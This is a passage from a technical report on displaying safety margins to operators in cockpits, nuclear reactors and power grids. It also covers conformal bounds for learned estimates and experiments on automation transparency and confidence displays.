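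Ellerbroek, Rodriguez y Martin and colleagues (2015) found that pilots could correctly identify which actions the system was limiting but did not consistently notice changes in the aircraft's condition. *Design and evaluation of a Flight Envelope Protection haptic feedback system* later reported an experiment in which performance improved in both scenarios and workload did not change.

Van Baelen, Ellerbroek and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of a Haptic Feedback System for Flight Envelope Protection*, tested a redesigned haptic feedback system with 11 professional pilots. The stick gave a short tick when the aircraft reached the point where a protection begins, and became stiffer between that point and the outer limit. It shook close to a stall. If centring the stick was not enough to recover, its neutral position moved to where the pilot needed to hold it.

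In one scenario, the pilots flew into windshear, an abrupt change in wind that can push an aircraft towards the ground. To lose as little height as possible, they had to climb with the wings close to stalling. One pilot felt the tick and kept pulling until the stick shook, then eased forward until the shaking stopped and pulled again. The designers had intended pilots to use the limit as a guide in this way.

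Haptic feedback made no significant difference to the pilots' overall performance or safety. But in windshear, it increased the share of time they spent inside the protected boundaries in normal law and reduced it in alternate law.

The researchers had expected something like the alternate-law result because of the theory of risk homeostasis. It holds that people keep their sense of risk constant, so they use extra protection to perform better rather than to be safer. Drivers with haptic lane-keeping support, for example, have driven faster. In alternate law, the stick gave pilots information about angle of attack that the display lacked, and they may have used it to fly closer to the limit.

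But the theory also predicts better performance, and the pilots in windshear did not lose less height. Individual flights could also have affected the averages. One pilot flew above a speed boundary that the researchers had set 20 knots below the maximum and that no display showed. With the feedback, he knew he was above it but stayed there longer. Another slowed down without extending the flaps far enough. Faults in the simulated control system also made the aircraft oscillate on some flights.

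In a second scenario, with ice and in alternate law, the stick's feedback seemed to conflict with the display. The stick responded to angle of attack, so its warnings began well above the displayed minimum speed. The pilots felt less in control with the feedback, even though it was based on better information.

*Flying by Feeling* (Van Baelen, van Paassen and colleagues, 2021) reports on two further designs. The first used only vibrations that indicated which way to correct. Twenty-four private and light-aircraft pilots flew four windshear recoveries with the vibrations and four without. They lost an average of 286 metres of height with them and 294 without, which is not a significant difference. Pilots who began with the vibrations seemed to learn faster, but statistical tests did not confirm this.

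The other design pushed the stick away from the limit. Twelve pilots flew four runs with this force and then four without it. On the first run they lost an average of 316 metres of altitude, compared with 394 for pilots without feedback and 400 for pilots with vibrations. They also spent less time far beyond the angle-of-attack limit than the vibration group, a clearly significant difference. The difference from the group without feedback was not significant (p = 0.1), and that group flew about as safely after some practice.

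When the researchers switched off the force, some pilots flew worse and said they were missing information. Van Baelen and colleagues therefore suggest using vibrations for training and force for normal operation, as long as the force is always available. Constant availability is hard to guarantee in an aircraft, because a sensor failure that disables a protection could also remove the data the stick relies on.

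### Adding the missing marks

De Rooij and colleagues tried to make the haptic feedback easier to understand by showing its causes on the display. They added a load factor scale, angle-of-attack marks, and new limits on the speed and bank scales. Yellow marked the start of the protected zone and red marked its outer limit. A bar grew thicker as the force on the stick increased, so the pilot could see which limit was causing the force.

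Fifteen Airbus pilots and one simulator instructor each flew 12 approaches in alternate law with haptic feedback, six with the standard display and six with the new one. The new display slightly reduced the time spent outside the envelope but did not clearly improve the other measurements. The pilots preferred it and said it helped them understand the stick.

The main results exclude the three worst flights, all flown with the new display. Two pilots stalled in windshear and crashed, and a third stalled during an ordinary turn. The researchers repeated these flights. One of the pilots who crashed said he had relied on the new angle-of-attack mark instead of following the windshear procedure. The third pilot said he had lost concentration. Three flights are too few to show that the display was to blame, though it was meant to prevent stalls.

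### Whether pilots use up a margin they can see

The engineers Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed ecological interface design, an approach that favours showing operators the limits on what they can do. Designers can't foresee every fault, so a recommended action will sometimes be wrong. If operators can see what is physically possible and how the limits are connected, they can work out their own solution. By this standard, a collision advisory shows too little, and separate marks for speed, bank and pitch don't show how those limits are connected.

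In *Designing Human-Centered Automation and Cockpit Displays to Enhance Pilot Situation Awareness*, a laboratory describes a prototype display that plots the aircraft's state on five graphs, each showing a safe area for two related quantities. The pilot flies, and the automation intervenes only when the pilot's inputs would lead to loss of control. The laboratory had not yet tested the design with pilots. In *Design and Evaluation of a Constraint-Based Head-Up Display for Helicopter Obstacle Avoidance*, Friesen, Pavel and colleagues compare a display that advises the pilot how to avoid an obstacle with one that shows the limits on the helicopter's movement.

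Pilots who can see exactly where a physical limit lies may fly closer to it. *Risk Perception in Ecological Information Systems* (Comans, Borst and colleagues, 2014) proposes displaying both the physical limit and the margin that safety rules require. A terrain display, for example, would show a mountain and the minimum height for clearing it safely. The pilot could still use the room below that height in an emergency but would know that doing so breaks a rule.

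The simulator experiments suggest that the effect of showing pilots a limit more accurately depends on what they believed before. In the NASA icing approach, the conventional display made the margin look larger than it was, and crews moved away from the limit once they saw the correct margin. In the Delft windshear scenario in alternate law, the stick gave pilots more precise information about a limit they had to approach anyway, and they spent more time near it. Flying closer to a limit can be the right choice in windshear, where an overly cautious pilot may hit the ground.

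The remedy works only if the warning boundary is in a sensible place. De Rooij and colleagues compared their protected zone with data from 10,066 A320 flights. Aircraft generally stayed well inside the boundary with flaps retracted, but most appeared to fly beyond it with flaps at setting 3, because the researchers had placed it 20 knots below the maximum speed, a margin airlines don't use. At that flap setting, the yellow warning would appear during ordinary approaches, and pilots would soon learn to ignore it.

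## Calculated margins in nuclear and power-grid control rooms

In nuclear and power-grid control rooms, computers have to calculate some of the most important margins from other measurements because no sensor measures them directly. These margins include how far the water in a reactor is from boiling and how much more electricity a city can draw before its voltage collapses. A pilot, by contrast, can still read the airspeed from an instrument when the speed limit changes.

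### Distance from boiling

In a pressurised water reactor, water carries heat away from the core, and high pressure keeps the water liquid. The subcooling margin is how much hotter the water could get before it boiled:

subcooling margin = boiling temperature at the present pressure − coolant temperature.

At 15.5 MPa, which is about the normal operating pressure, water boils near 345 °C, so coolant at 300 °C has a margin of 45 °C. If the pressure fell to about 8.6 MPa, the coolant would start to boil while still at 300 °C, and an operator watching only the temperature would see nothing wrong.

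The calculated margin is also more sensitive to a faulty pressure reading when pressure is low. A reading 0.5 MPa too high adds less than 3 °C to the margin near 15.5 MPa, but almost 5 °C near 7 MPa.

At the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, a relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open. Coolant escaped through it for more than two hours. A light on the control panel showed the operators that the valve had received the signal to close, but not whether it had closed.

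The pressure fell until the coolant boiled. The control room had gauges for pressure and temperature, but no instrument used them to calculate the margin to boiling. To find it, an operator had to suspect boiling, read both gauges and look up the boiling temperature in a table, while more than 100 alarms were going off.

Instead, the operators judged the amount of coolant by the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure with a cushion of steam. Steam forming elsewhere in the cooling circuit pushed water into this tank, so its level rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators had learned in training never to let the pressuriser fill completely, so they cut back the emergency water that the plant was pumping in automatically, and about half the core melted.

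After the accident, the NRC required subcooling monitors, which continuously look up the boiling point at the current pressure and subtract the coolant temperature from it. While water and steam are present together, these monitors can't show how much water the reactor has lost, because the temperature stays at the boiling point and the margin reads about zero. The margin turns clearly negative only when part of the core is above the water and heats the steam beyond the boiling point. Plants therefore also added instruments that estimate the water level in the reactor vessel.

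The NRC also required a safety parameter display system, which shows the most important readings in one place. It covers the nuclear reaction, core cooling, the integrity of the cooling circuit, radioactivity and conditions in the containment building. The display did not have to meet the reliability standards for safety equipment, so the NRC wanted operators to practise handling accidents with and without it.

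### The calculators that shut the reactor down

The manufacturer Combustion Engineering used computers to calculate how close the reactor fuel was to damage. According to *Digital core monitoring and protection systems*, a paper on the company's System 80 reactors, operators should be able to see their margins at all times, and an automatic system should be ready to shut the reactor down. Combustion Engineering assigned these two jobs to separate computer systems.

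Both systems watch two quantities. One is the departure-from-nucleate-boiling ratio, or DNBR. Small bubbles forming on a fuel rod carry heat away well, but if the rod gives off too much heat, the bubbles merge into a film of steam that insulates it. The ratio measures the distance to that point:

DNBR = heat flow at which the film would form / actual heat flow.

At a ratio of 2, the heat flow at that spot could double before the film formed. The other quantity is local power density, the power produced per unit length of fuel rod, which must stay low enough that the centre of the fuel does not melt.

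The core protection calculators shut the reactor down if either quantity gets too close to its limit. The NRC's *Core Operating Limit Supervisory System (COLSS)* (2008), a training manual, gives the limits as a DNBR of 1.2 and a power density of 21 kilowatts per foot (about 69 per metre). The calculators should keep the fuel within both limits during any disturbance engineers expect in the plant's life.

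CE Nuclear Power's *Common Qualified Platform Core Protection Calculator System* (2000) describes a design for replacement calculators with four separate channels. Each channel receives the temperatures of the water entering and leaving the reactor, the pressure, coolant pump speeds, control rod positions and readings from neutron detectors at three heights outside the core. A diagram in the NRC's training slides, *Core Protection Calculators*, shows each channel estimating reactor power once from the water temperatures and once from the neutron detectors, and using the higher estimate.

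The reactor shuts down when at least two of the four channels signal a shutdown for the same quantity. Each channel also raises an earlier alarm, and if two channels raise it, they block withdrawal of the control rods, which would increase the power. Meters in the control room show the margin to automatic shutdown for both quantities.

If a channel detects a fault that could impair its protection, it sends a shutdown signal, as it would if the fuel had reached its limit. A signal from any one of the other three channels is then enough to stop the reactor, so a fault makes an unnecessary shutdown more likely but does not weaken the protection. Staff can also bypass a channel for tests, in which case stopping the reactor requires signals from two of the remaining three.

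### The power the reactor could safely reach

The core operating limit supervisory system (COLSS) helps operators keep the reactor within stricter operating limits, which leave enough margin for the calculators to shut it down in time. COLSS cannot shut down the reactor itself.

| | Core protection calculators | COLSS |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Shut the reactor down | Help operators stay within operating limits |
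| Neutron detectors | Three heights outside the core, for each channel | Five heights on 56 strings inside the core |
| Margin shown | DNBR and local power density, each relative to its shutdown setting | Reactor power relative to the lowest power limit |
| Response to a serious fault | The channel calls for a shutdown | An alarm alerts the operators |

COLSS first works out how power is distributed through the core. It then keeps the shape of that distribution and tries different levels of total power in the calculation until it finds the highest that would respect the DNBR limit. It finds another power limit for local power density in a similar way. The margin on the display is

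power margin = lowest of (DNBR power limit, power density limit, licensed power) − actual power.

Suppose the DNBR limit is 108 per cent of full power, the power density limit is 104, the licensed power is 100 and the reactor is running at 98. The margin is 2 points. If power becomes concentrated in one part of the core and the density limit drops to 97, the margin falls to −1, although total power is unchanged.

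Operators can easily act on a margin in units of power because they control power. If the margin were expressed as a DNBR, they would have to work out how much to reduce power. Separate meters show the DNBR and density limits, so operators can also see which limit has changed, unlike a helicopter pilot who has only a first limit indicator.

Operators are not shown the reasons for the limits. The DNBR limit allows for sudden disturbances such as the loss of all four coolant pumps. The power density limit is meant to keep the metal around the fuel below 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C) if a pipe breaks and the reactor loses its coolant. It holds power density in normal operation lower than would be needed just to keep the fuel from melting during expected disturbances. According to the training manual, operators need not consult the written limits while COLSS is working and its required checks are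 up to date.

### When the calculation is unavailable

If COLSS fails, the operators can read DNBR and power density from the protection calculators instead, but they must use the most restrictive of the four channels. The calculators have to be fast and reliable, so they use less accurate sensors and simpler methods, and their results include a larger allowance for error. According to the NRC, the operators will probably have to reduce power, by as much as 10 per cent.

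This arrangement gives operators a clear rule. When their best calculation is unavailable, they use a cruder one and stay further from the limit, so the plant generates less electricity. If the plant loses the protection calculators as well, it may have to shut down. Nuclear Engineering International lists a 2005 report from the utility APS on a shutdown that the plant's operating rules required because its core protection calculators were inoperable.

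### Numbers that people type in

Both systems depend on values that operators enter by hand. COLSS calculates reactor power in three ways and regularly corrects the two faster calculations to match the most accurate, a heat balance of the steam generators. The heat balance requires the flow rate of blowdown, the water drained from the steam generators to remove impurities. An operator enters this rate, which COLSS does not measure.

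If that figure is too high, COLSS underestimates how much steam the plant is making and calculates too low a power. Operators then see more margin than they have. The plant also uses this heat balance to calibrate the protection calculators each day, so the error can spread to all four channels. Using four channels protects against a broken sensor in one of them, but not against an error they all share. Before COLSS existed, wrong readings of the water flow into the steam generators caused the same kind of error, and some plants ran above 100 per cent power as a result.

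COLSS can detect when one side of the core is producing more power than the other, but a protection calculator cannot, because each channel receives signals only from its own detectors. The two systems do not communicate, since only the calculators count as safety equipment. An operator therefore also enters the same assumed imbalance, initially 2 per cent, into both systems. COLSS raises an alarm if the real imbalance exceeds the value it was given, so the alarm works only if the two values match.

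### How much more load a grid can carry

A power grid also has a margin that no sensor measures. The voltage-stability margin is the amount by which demand in an area could rise before the grid could no longer hold up the voltage there. In a simple case, lines with a reactance X (their opposition to alternating current) connect a power station at voltage E to a city. If the city's load needs no reactive power, which is the part of alternating-current power that supports voltage without doing useful work, then

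maximum load = E² / 2X.

Suppose two identical lines can together supply 2,000 MW and the city is using 900 MW, so the margin is 1,100 MW. If one line fails, the reactance X doubles and the maximum falls to 1,000 MW, leaving a margin of 100 MW.

The voltage is a poor guide to this danger. With both lines working, the voltage in the city is about 97 per cent of the voltage at the power station, which looks healthy. After the failure it drops to about 85 per cent, and at 71 per cent it collapses. On a real grid, equipment that supports the voltage can keep it close to normal until the margin has almost gone. Operators therefore need to know in advance what the margin would be after a failure.

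A computer can simulate such failures, but it first needs a consistent picture of the whole grid. Meters do not cover every point, and their readings contain errors and never fit together perfectly. A program called a state estimator finds the voltages x that best explain the measurements z by minimising

Σ [(zᵢ − hᵢ(x)) / σᵢ]².

Here hᵢ(x) is what meter i should read if the voltages are x, and σᵢ is the typical error of that meter, so accurate meters get more weight. The formula for hᵢ depends on which lines are connected. If the program treats a disconnected line as in service, the measurements may not fit any possible state of the grid. The program may then find no solution, or a wrong one that makes every margin calculated from it unreliable.

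### Ohio, August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout that began in Ohio cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Two sets of tools that should have warned operators had stopped working properly that afternoon.

The Midwest Independent System Operator, which oversaw the region's grid, normally ran its state estimator every five minutes. Shortly after noon, the results stopped matching the measurements because the program had not received the information that a line in Indiana was out of service. An analyst switched off the automatic runs, corrected the problem and forgot to switch them on again. Staff noticed this at about 14:40, but by then another line had failed and the program had not been updated. The tools returned to full automatic operation at 16:04, about two minutes before the failures began to spread out of control.

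The alarm software at FirstEnergy, the utility that ran the lines around Cleveland, failed at 14:14. The utility's operators did not know this for more than an hour and took the lack of alarms to mean nothing was wrong. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major lines sagged into trees and disconnected. Neighbouring companies phoned to report trouble, but the FirstEnergy operators had no alarms to confirm these reports and did not grasp how serious the trouble was.

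Overgrown trees, not the software failures, caused the lines to disconnect, but the failures used up the time people had to respond. U.S. and Canadian investigators concluded that cutting about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron could have prevented the wider blackout.

Even a working display of each line's margin could have misled the operators, because the ratings assumed that the space beneath the lines was clear. The three lines were carrying about 44, 88 and 93 per cent of their rated load when they failed.

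### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

In the blackout of 28 April 2025, the voltage rose instead of falling. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, summarizes the official expert panel's conclusions in *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026). Oscillations, weak control of voltage and reactive power, and rapid cuts in generation made the voltage in Spain rise quickly. Power plants disconnected one after another, and all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power.

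*Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (UK Energy Research Centre, 2026) quotes the panel's finding that ineffective voltage control in Spain was the key phenomenon. More inertia, the energy stored in heavy spinning machines, would not have kept the system together.

A power plant can hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power. If it disconnects, the voltage can rise further and make the next plant disconnect. The margin then depends on the voltage at which each plant's own protection acts. The panel names generators' protection settings as one of the factors. If some plants disconnect at a lower voltage than the grid operator expects, a margin based on the official voltage limit will be too large.

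The panel's final report refers to "limited observability", according to Balkan Green Energy News' *ENTSO-E publishes final report on 2025 Spain-Portugal blackout*. Observability is how well operators can determine the state of the grid from the available measurements. The report says this limitation made the other problems worse, including the behaviour of small generators on local networks. The panel also recommends better monitoring and more data exchange. In Ohio, by contrast, much of the necessary information existed, but the tools meant to use it had stopped working.

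The operators also had very little time, as the cascade lasted about 90 seconds according to Digital Substation. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* (2025) reports, however, that the voltage in Spain became more variable from around 09:00 and began to vary significantly shortly after 10:30, two hours before the blackout. A margin display could have been useful during those two hours, but in the last 90 seconds only automatic protection could realistically have responded.

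### Is the number still valid?

A calculated margin can look normal after the calculation behind it has failed, so the display has to show whether the number is valid. COLSS checks whether each sensor reading is within a possible range. If a reading is outside that range, COLSS raises an alarm and switches to a backup sensor if it can. If there is no backup, it marks the affected calculation as bad, along with any later calculation that depends on it and has no alternative source.

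COLSS also compares pairs of sensors that measure the same thing. If their readings disagree but both are possible, the computer cannot determine which is wrong, so it alerts the operator and keeps using both. A display that showed only the final margin would omit this disagreement, which the operator needs to know about.

The COLSS margin alarm also sounds when someone turns the program off or when its power figures are invalid. FirstEnergy's operators had no such signal, so when their alarm system failed, it looked to them as if nothing was wrong. Any alarm that people rely on needs an independent check that it is still running.

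A validity mark can lose its meaning if it is always on. According to the manual, Arkansas Nuclear One Unit 2 normally runs with one of its three power calculations marked as bad, because the hot coolant does not mix well enough for accurate temperature readings at high power. Operators there have to distinguish a mark they see every day from a new fault.

### How old is it?

A valid number can still be out of date. At Three Mile Island, the alarm printer fell more than two hours behind. In Ohio, the last good state estimate no longer matched the state of the grid.

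Even a display that updates regularly can lag if its values are smoothed, as with the low-speed markings on aircraft. The COLSS margin meter shows an average over 100 seconds. If power rises by 5 per cent a minute, the fastest steady change COLSS is designed for, the average lags by 4 to 5 points. The meter could then show a margin of 4 points when none is left. To compensate, COLSS has a second alarm that uses the latest values and goes off when power is 2 points over the limit. At that rate of increase, it sounds 24 seconds after power passes the limit, well before the average reaches the limit.

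An estimate's age matters more when the margin can change quickly. If demand rises by 20 MW a minute, a five-minute-old estimate overstates a grid's margin by 100 MW. But in the example of the city with two lines, losing one line removes 1,000 MW at once. Grid operators therefore need to know when the last calculation ran and what has changed since.

### What is it based on?

When operators doubt a margin, they need to see the measurements behind it. *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of an automatic system that keeps a leaking tank full by pumping in more water. The level looks normal until the pump can no longer keep up, and then the operators have to find out quickly whether the automation or the tank has failed. A display that includes both the automation and the tank can help them.

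Much of this information can appear only on request, because showing every measurement all the time would recreate the crowded panels of Three Mile Island. The information still has to be easy to reach. On the protection calculators that CE Nuclear Power wanted to replace, an operator had to scroll through 18 entries to see which of up to six sensors had failed and when.

O'Hara and colleagues also want displays to indicate how reliable the automation is, but they found no settled way to measure or show this for complex tools. Many of the studies they reviewed tested students on simple tasks. Later experiments on automation transparency have examined how much of the automation's reasoning to show. Rules for AI in infrastructure may cover learned models that estimate a grid's margin. Such models would depend on the same measurements as conventional ones.

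Some readings that look like raw measurements are also partly calculated. The neutron detectors inside the core respond slowly, because most of their signal comes from a radioactive decay with a half-life of 42 seconds, so COLSS predicts where each reading will settle. A reading is also a poor check on a calculated number if both depend on the same calibration. The manual therefore tells operators to watch the plant's electrical output. If the generator produces more electricity while the calculated reactor power stays the same, the calculation may be wrong.

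## Showing the uncertainty and the reasons behind a learned estimate

Operators can trust a subcooling monitor's figure for the boiling point of water because physicists have measured boiling points precisely and tabulated them. No comparable table exists for a learned estimate, which is a value from a model fitted to data. If engineers train a model on past disturbances to estimate how much load a power grid can carry, they know its error only for the cases they tested. Any error in the estimated limit produces an equal error in the margin.

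Operators cannot see this risk from a single number. For example, if the estimated limit is 100 and the current value is 85, the display shows a margin of 15. If the model's errors follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 5, the true limit is below 85 in about one case in 740. If the standard deviation is 15, the display still shows a margin of 15, but the true limit is below 85 in about one case in six.

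### A bound calculated from past errors

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a model's past errors to put a bound on its next one. Engineers need a set of calibration cases that they didn't use to train the model and whose true limits they know, for instance from physical tests. For each case, they calculate how far the model overestimated the limit:

overestimate = estimated limit − true limit.

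For an upper limit, overestimates are the dangerous errors because they make the margin look too large. The engineers sort the n overestimates from smallest to largest and take the one at position

k = (n + 1) × coverage, rounded up.

Coverage is the share of new cases in which the bound should hold. With 199 calibration cases and 95 per cent coverage, the computer uses the 190th smallest overestimate, because (199 + 1) × 0.95 = 190. If that overestimate is 12, the computer subtracts 12 from every new estimate. An estimated limit of 100 becomes 88, and the margin at a present value of 85 falls from 15 to 3.

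This works because, if the new case arises in the same way as the 199 known ones, its unknown overestimate is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in a sorted list of all the overestimates. The chance that it is no larger than the 190th calibration value is therefore 190 in 200, or 95 per cent.

This argument doesn't assume a bell curve or require any understanding of the model, so it works even for an opaque neural network. A poor model still gets a valid bound, but the computer has to subtract more, which leaves the operator less room.

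### What the 95 per cent leaves out

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new case could have swapped places with any of the calibration cases. New conditions, such as ice, a rebuilt power line or a worn sensor, break this assumption and can cause errors larger than any in the calibration set. If the model overestimates the limit by 30 in such conditions, the true limit is 70, and a machine running at 85 is 15 past it while the display shows a margin of 3.

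Engineers can make the allowance vary by dividing each calibration error by the model's estimate of its uncertainty. If the 190th smallest result is 2, the allowance is twice the uncertainty. An uncertainty of 6 then gives an allowance of 12, and an uncertainty of 9 gives 18, which puts the bound at 82, below the present value. This helps in new conditions only if the uncertainty estimate rises there, and that estimate can be low even when the model is wrong about data unlike any it has seen.

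The 95 per cent is also an average over all cases. If 20 out of 200 flights were in ice, the bound could hold on all 180 ordinary flights and only 10 of the icy ones, and its coverage would still be 95 per cent. For a crew in ice, the bound would hold only half the time. Engineers can calculate a separate bound for ice if they have enough calibration cases from icy flights.

Coverage in later use also depends on which calibration cases the engineers happen to collect. With 199 cases, it will usually be between 92 and 97 per cent.

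Errors also tend to persist. If a model's estimate of the ice on a wing is wrong, it will probably stay wrong until the ice has gone. An error rate of one in twenty can therefore mean that the limit is wrong for the whole of one flight in twenty, rather than for three seconds of every minute.

Safety equipment usually has to meet much stricter targets than 95 per cent. The ETCS target for commanding a train's brakes, for example, allows one dangerous failure per billion hours. If a computer recalculated a 95 per cent bound once an hour, with independent errors, the bound would be wrong about once every 20 hours, or 50 million times as often as the ETCS target allows. This comparison is rough, because a wrong bound does harm only if the machine also passes the true limit.

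To give a finite bound, the method needs at least 19 calibration cases for 95 per cent coverage, 999 for 99.9 per cent, and almost a billion for one miss in a billion. Collecting that many cases isn't realistic. A learned bound can help an operator make decisions, but a hazardous process also needs another safeguard.

### Four ways to show uncertainty

A designer can show the uncertainty in the example in at least four ways:

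| Display | What the operator sees | What the operator still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | A margin between 3 and 27 | Whether present conditions resemble the tested ones |
| Conservative bound | A margin of 3 | How much of the lost margin is due to uncertainty |
| Confidence trend | A margin of 15 and a graph of falling confidence | How much extra distance to keep |
| "Outside tested conditions" flag | A margin of 15 and a warning | How large the error is, and in which direction |

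The interval in the table assumes the model is equally likely to err in either direction. It is a 90 per cent interval, with a 5 per cent chance of a miss at each end, so its lower end matches the one-sided 95 per cent bound. The upper end is of little use to an operator who must stay below the limit, and it may encourage some operators to go further than they should.

A conservative bound is the easiest to act on because the operator has only one number to follow. However, it does not show why the margin is small. If the margin is 3 because the machine is close to its limit, the operator should back off. If it is 3 because the estimate is poor, a better measurement may restore most of the margin. Showing marks at both 88 and 100 would help the operator distinguish these cases, but some operators might aim for the higher mark, as with the ETCS intervention speed.

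A confidence trend shows when the estimate is getting worse, which may prompt an operator to look for the cause early. But it doesn't convert the lost confidence into a quantity the operator can control, such as speed in knots or power in megawatts.

The flag is the only one of the four that directly addresses the exchangeability assumption. A monitor produces it by comparing the model's inputs with the training and calibration data. The monitor can detect an unusual temperature, but not a change that no sensor measures, so the absence of a flag doesn't prove that conditions are familiar. Designers have to decide in advance what operators should do when the flag appears. Nuclear operators who lose COLSS, for instance, switch to a cruder calculation and usually reduce power.

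### What people do with confidence information

An early test of a confidence display used a neural network that helped pilots detect and handle ice on the aircraft. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, divided 30 instructor pilots into two groups, and each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Both groups knew the system's overall reliability, but only one also saw its confidence at each moment.

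The pilots with updated confidence information had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were more likely to reverse their first response if it didn't work, and they judged the system's accuracy more precisely.

Later research complicates this result. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports an experiment in which 131 students each chose the better of two uncrewed vehicles in each of 200 missions. A computer recommended one of them and was right 75 per cent of the time. For about half the students, a label showed whether the computer was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they had learned meant 90 or 60 per cent.

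The labels did not improve overall accuracy, speed, workload or trust, although the students used them. When the labels showed lower confidence, the students rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice. They also took longer and reported a higher workload. High and low confidence appeared equally often, so the effects roughly cancelled out.

Low-confidence advice was less reliable in the icing experiment than in the student experiment. In the icing experiment, it was right only 25 per cent of the time, and some pilots rejected all of it, which worked well. In the student experiment, it was right 60 per cent of the time. A student who followed all the high-confidence advice and rejected the rest would have been right on 65 per cent of missions, compared with 75 per cent for one who always followed the computer.

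Confidence information therefore helps most when it gives people a reason to change their decision. For a safety limit, it does this when the uncertainty is large enough that the machine may already be past the limit. An operator can ignore an uncertainty of 12 when the margin is 50, but not when it is 10.

Confidence information helped participants in *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 272 people online to predict whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. Most participants had help from a model that was right 80 per cent of the time. One group saw the model's confidence in each prediction, and another saw how accurate it had been for similar people. The researchers estimated that accuracy by training a decision tree, a simple branching set of rules, on the model's mistakes.

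Both kinds of information helped participants judge when to trust the model, and the accuracy for similar people seemed to help slightly more. This is encouraging for displays meant to mark a model's known weak spots, such as an "outside tested conditions" flag. But the participants found out after every decision whether they had been right. Operators who stay within a safety limit rarely find out where the true limit was, so they have fewer chances to learn how far to trust an estimate. The task was also very different from control-room work, and the decision tree identified the model's mistakes with only 66 per cent accuracy.

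### Reasons are a separate kind of information

Operators may need to see both how wrong an estimate might be and what it depends on, since an estimate with a clear explanation can still be inaccurate. If a grid's margin suddenly drops, an explanation could point to a disconnected line, and an uncertainty interval could show how far off the model's estimate might be with that line disconnected.

The student experiment tested explanations separately from confidence labels. In half the missions, a more detailed display showed how the computer had scored each vehicle and which factors, such as rain, it had taken into account. With these details, students made more accurate decisions and reached correct decisions faster. They also reported a lower workload and more trust.

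The improvement came from students accepting right advice more often. They didn't reject wrong advice more often, even though the detailed display contained evidence of the computer's mistakes. For example, if the computer had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol was missing from its graph. The explanation made students more inclined to agree with the computer in general. Adding confidence labels didn't change this, though the researchers had hoped a low-confidence label would make students examine the reasons more closely.

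This is a serious weakness for a safety limit. An explanation that makes operators more willing to follow a correct limit is useful, but they also need to notice when the limit is wrong. If the computer can detect which factors the model has left out, listing them on the display might work better.

In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, when participants trusted the computer too much or too little, they saw a message telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. The messages didn't make their decisions more accurate, though detailed explanations again did. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues let people choose how much explanation to see, but this made them no more accurate than a fixed amount did. Showing explanations only part of the time may still reduce clutter, but this result gives no reason to expect better decisions.

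### Nuclear crews and visible automation

Experiments with professional operators have also given mixed results. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in full simulators of nuclear power plants. The experiments tested automation transparency, the principle that operators should be able to see what automation is responsible for, what it can do and what it is doing.

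In the first two experiments, the displays showed the activity of automation attached to individual parts of the plant. This automation included controllers, automatic protections and interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions are met. Crews performed better when they could see this activity.

In the third experiment, automation carried out the steps of operating procedures by itself, and separate displays showed what it was doing. Skraaning and Jamieson did not find the same benefits as before. They concluded that designers should not assume transparency works equally well for automation that acts more independently.

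One possible reason is that local automation is easier to explain. If a pump won't start, a symbol next to it can show that an interlock is blocking it. Automation that works through a procedure has a longer history and more possible next steps, so its display takes more effort to follow. But the third experiment changed both the type of automation and how the displays presented it, so it can't show which change mattered.

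A learned limit has something in common with both types. Like an interlock, it applies to a particular quantity and can be marked next to that quantity's reading, but the reasons for it may involve hundreds of measurements. The nuclear experiments support showing operators that a limit is active and what it affects, but they don't show that operators would benefit from seeing how a learned model calculated it.

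The word "transparency" can cause confusion because it has two senses. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) distinguishes "seeing into" automation, where operators can observe how it works, from "seeing through" it, where the technology works so smoothly that users don't notice it. The second sense is common in computer networking. A supplier could describe a hidden function as transparent in the second sense, while a buyer expects the first.

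Skraaning and colleagues also reviewed tests of the best-known model for designing transparent displays, which came out of US military research. It has three levels: the automation's goals, its reasons and the outcomes it predicts. Performance improved only sometimes as designers added levels. Effects on workload were mostly weak, and the few studies that measured people's awareness of the situation found small effects or none. Different teams had put different information at the same level, so the tests don't show which information helped. The detailed display in the student experiment drew on this model.

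### Judging a system by what it considers relevant

Air traffic controllers have their own methods for deciding which aircraft matter. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, used these methods to make two experimental systems easier to judge. The systems, Hawk and Falcon, instructed simulated aircraft to change height or direction. Hawk follows rules and Falcon searches for the best combined plan for several aircraft; neither is a learned model.

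When a controller selected an aircraft, coloured circles marked the other aircraft that limited where it could safely go. The systems had to keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles or 1,000 feet apart. Falcon's display also showed its planned routes, and both displays listed recent instructions.

Controllers watched the systems and commented aloud. In one case, Hawk marked an aircraft as relevant because a faster one was behind it. The controllers disagreed, because the second aircraft was catching up at only 12 knots and would need five minutes to gain one nautical mile. From the circle, they could see that Hawk was too cautious without having to follow its rules.

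Controllers valued Falcon's complete plans but found that they contained a lot to interpret. Hawk was generally easier to understand, though controllers were puzzled when it kept steering an aircraft that could have returned to its own route. The displays helped them decide whether a system deserved their trust, and they often concluded that it fell short of good controlling. They also became more negative about a system when it repeated a mistake.

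These sessions were preliminary, and the researchers did not measure whether the circles helped controllers catch dangerous errors. The approach still suggests a useful way to explain a learned limit. A grid display could highlight the two power lines that most influence the margin, instead of showing the model's internal calculations. An operator who knows that one of those lines has been out of service since morning would have a good reason to question the result.

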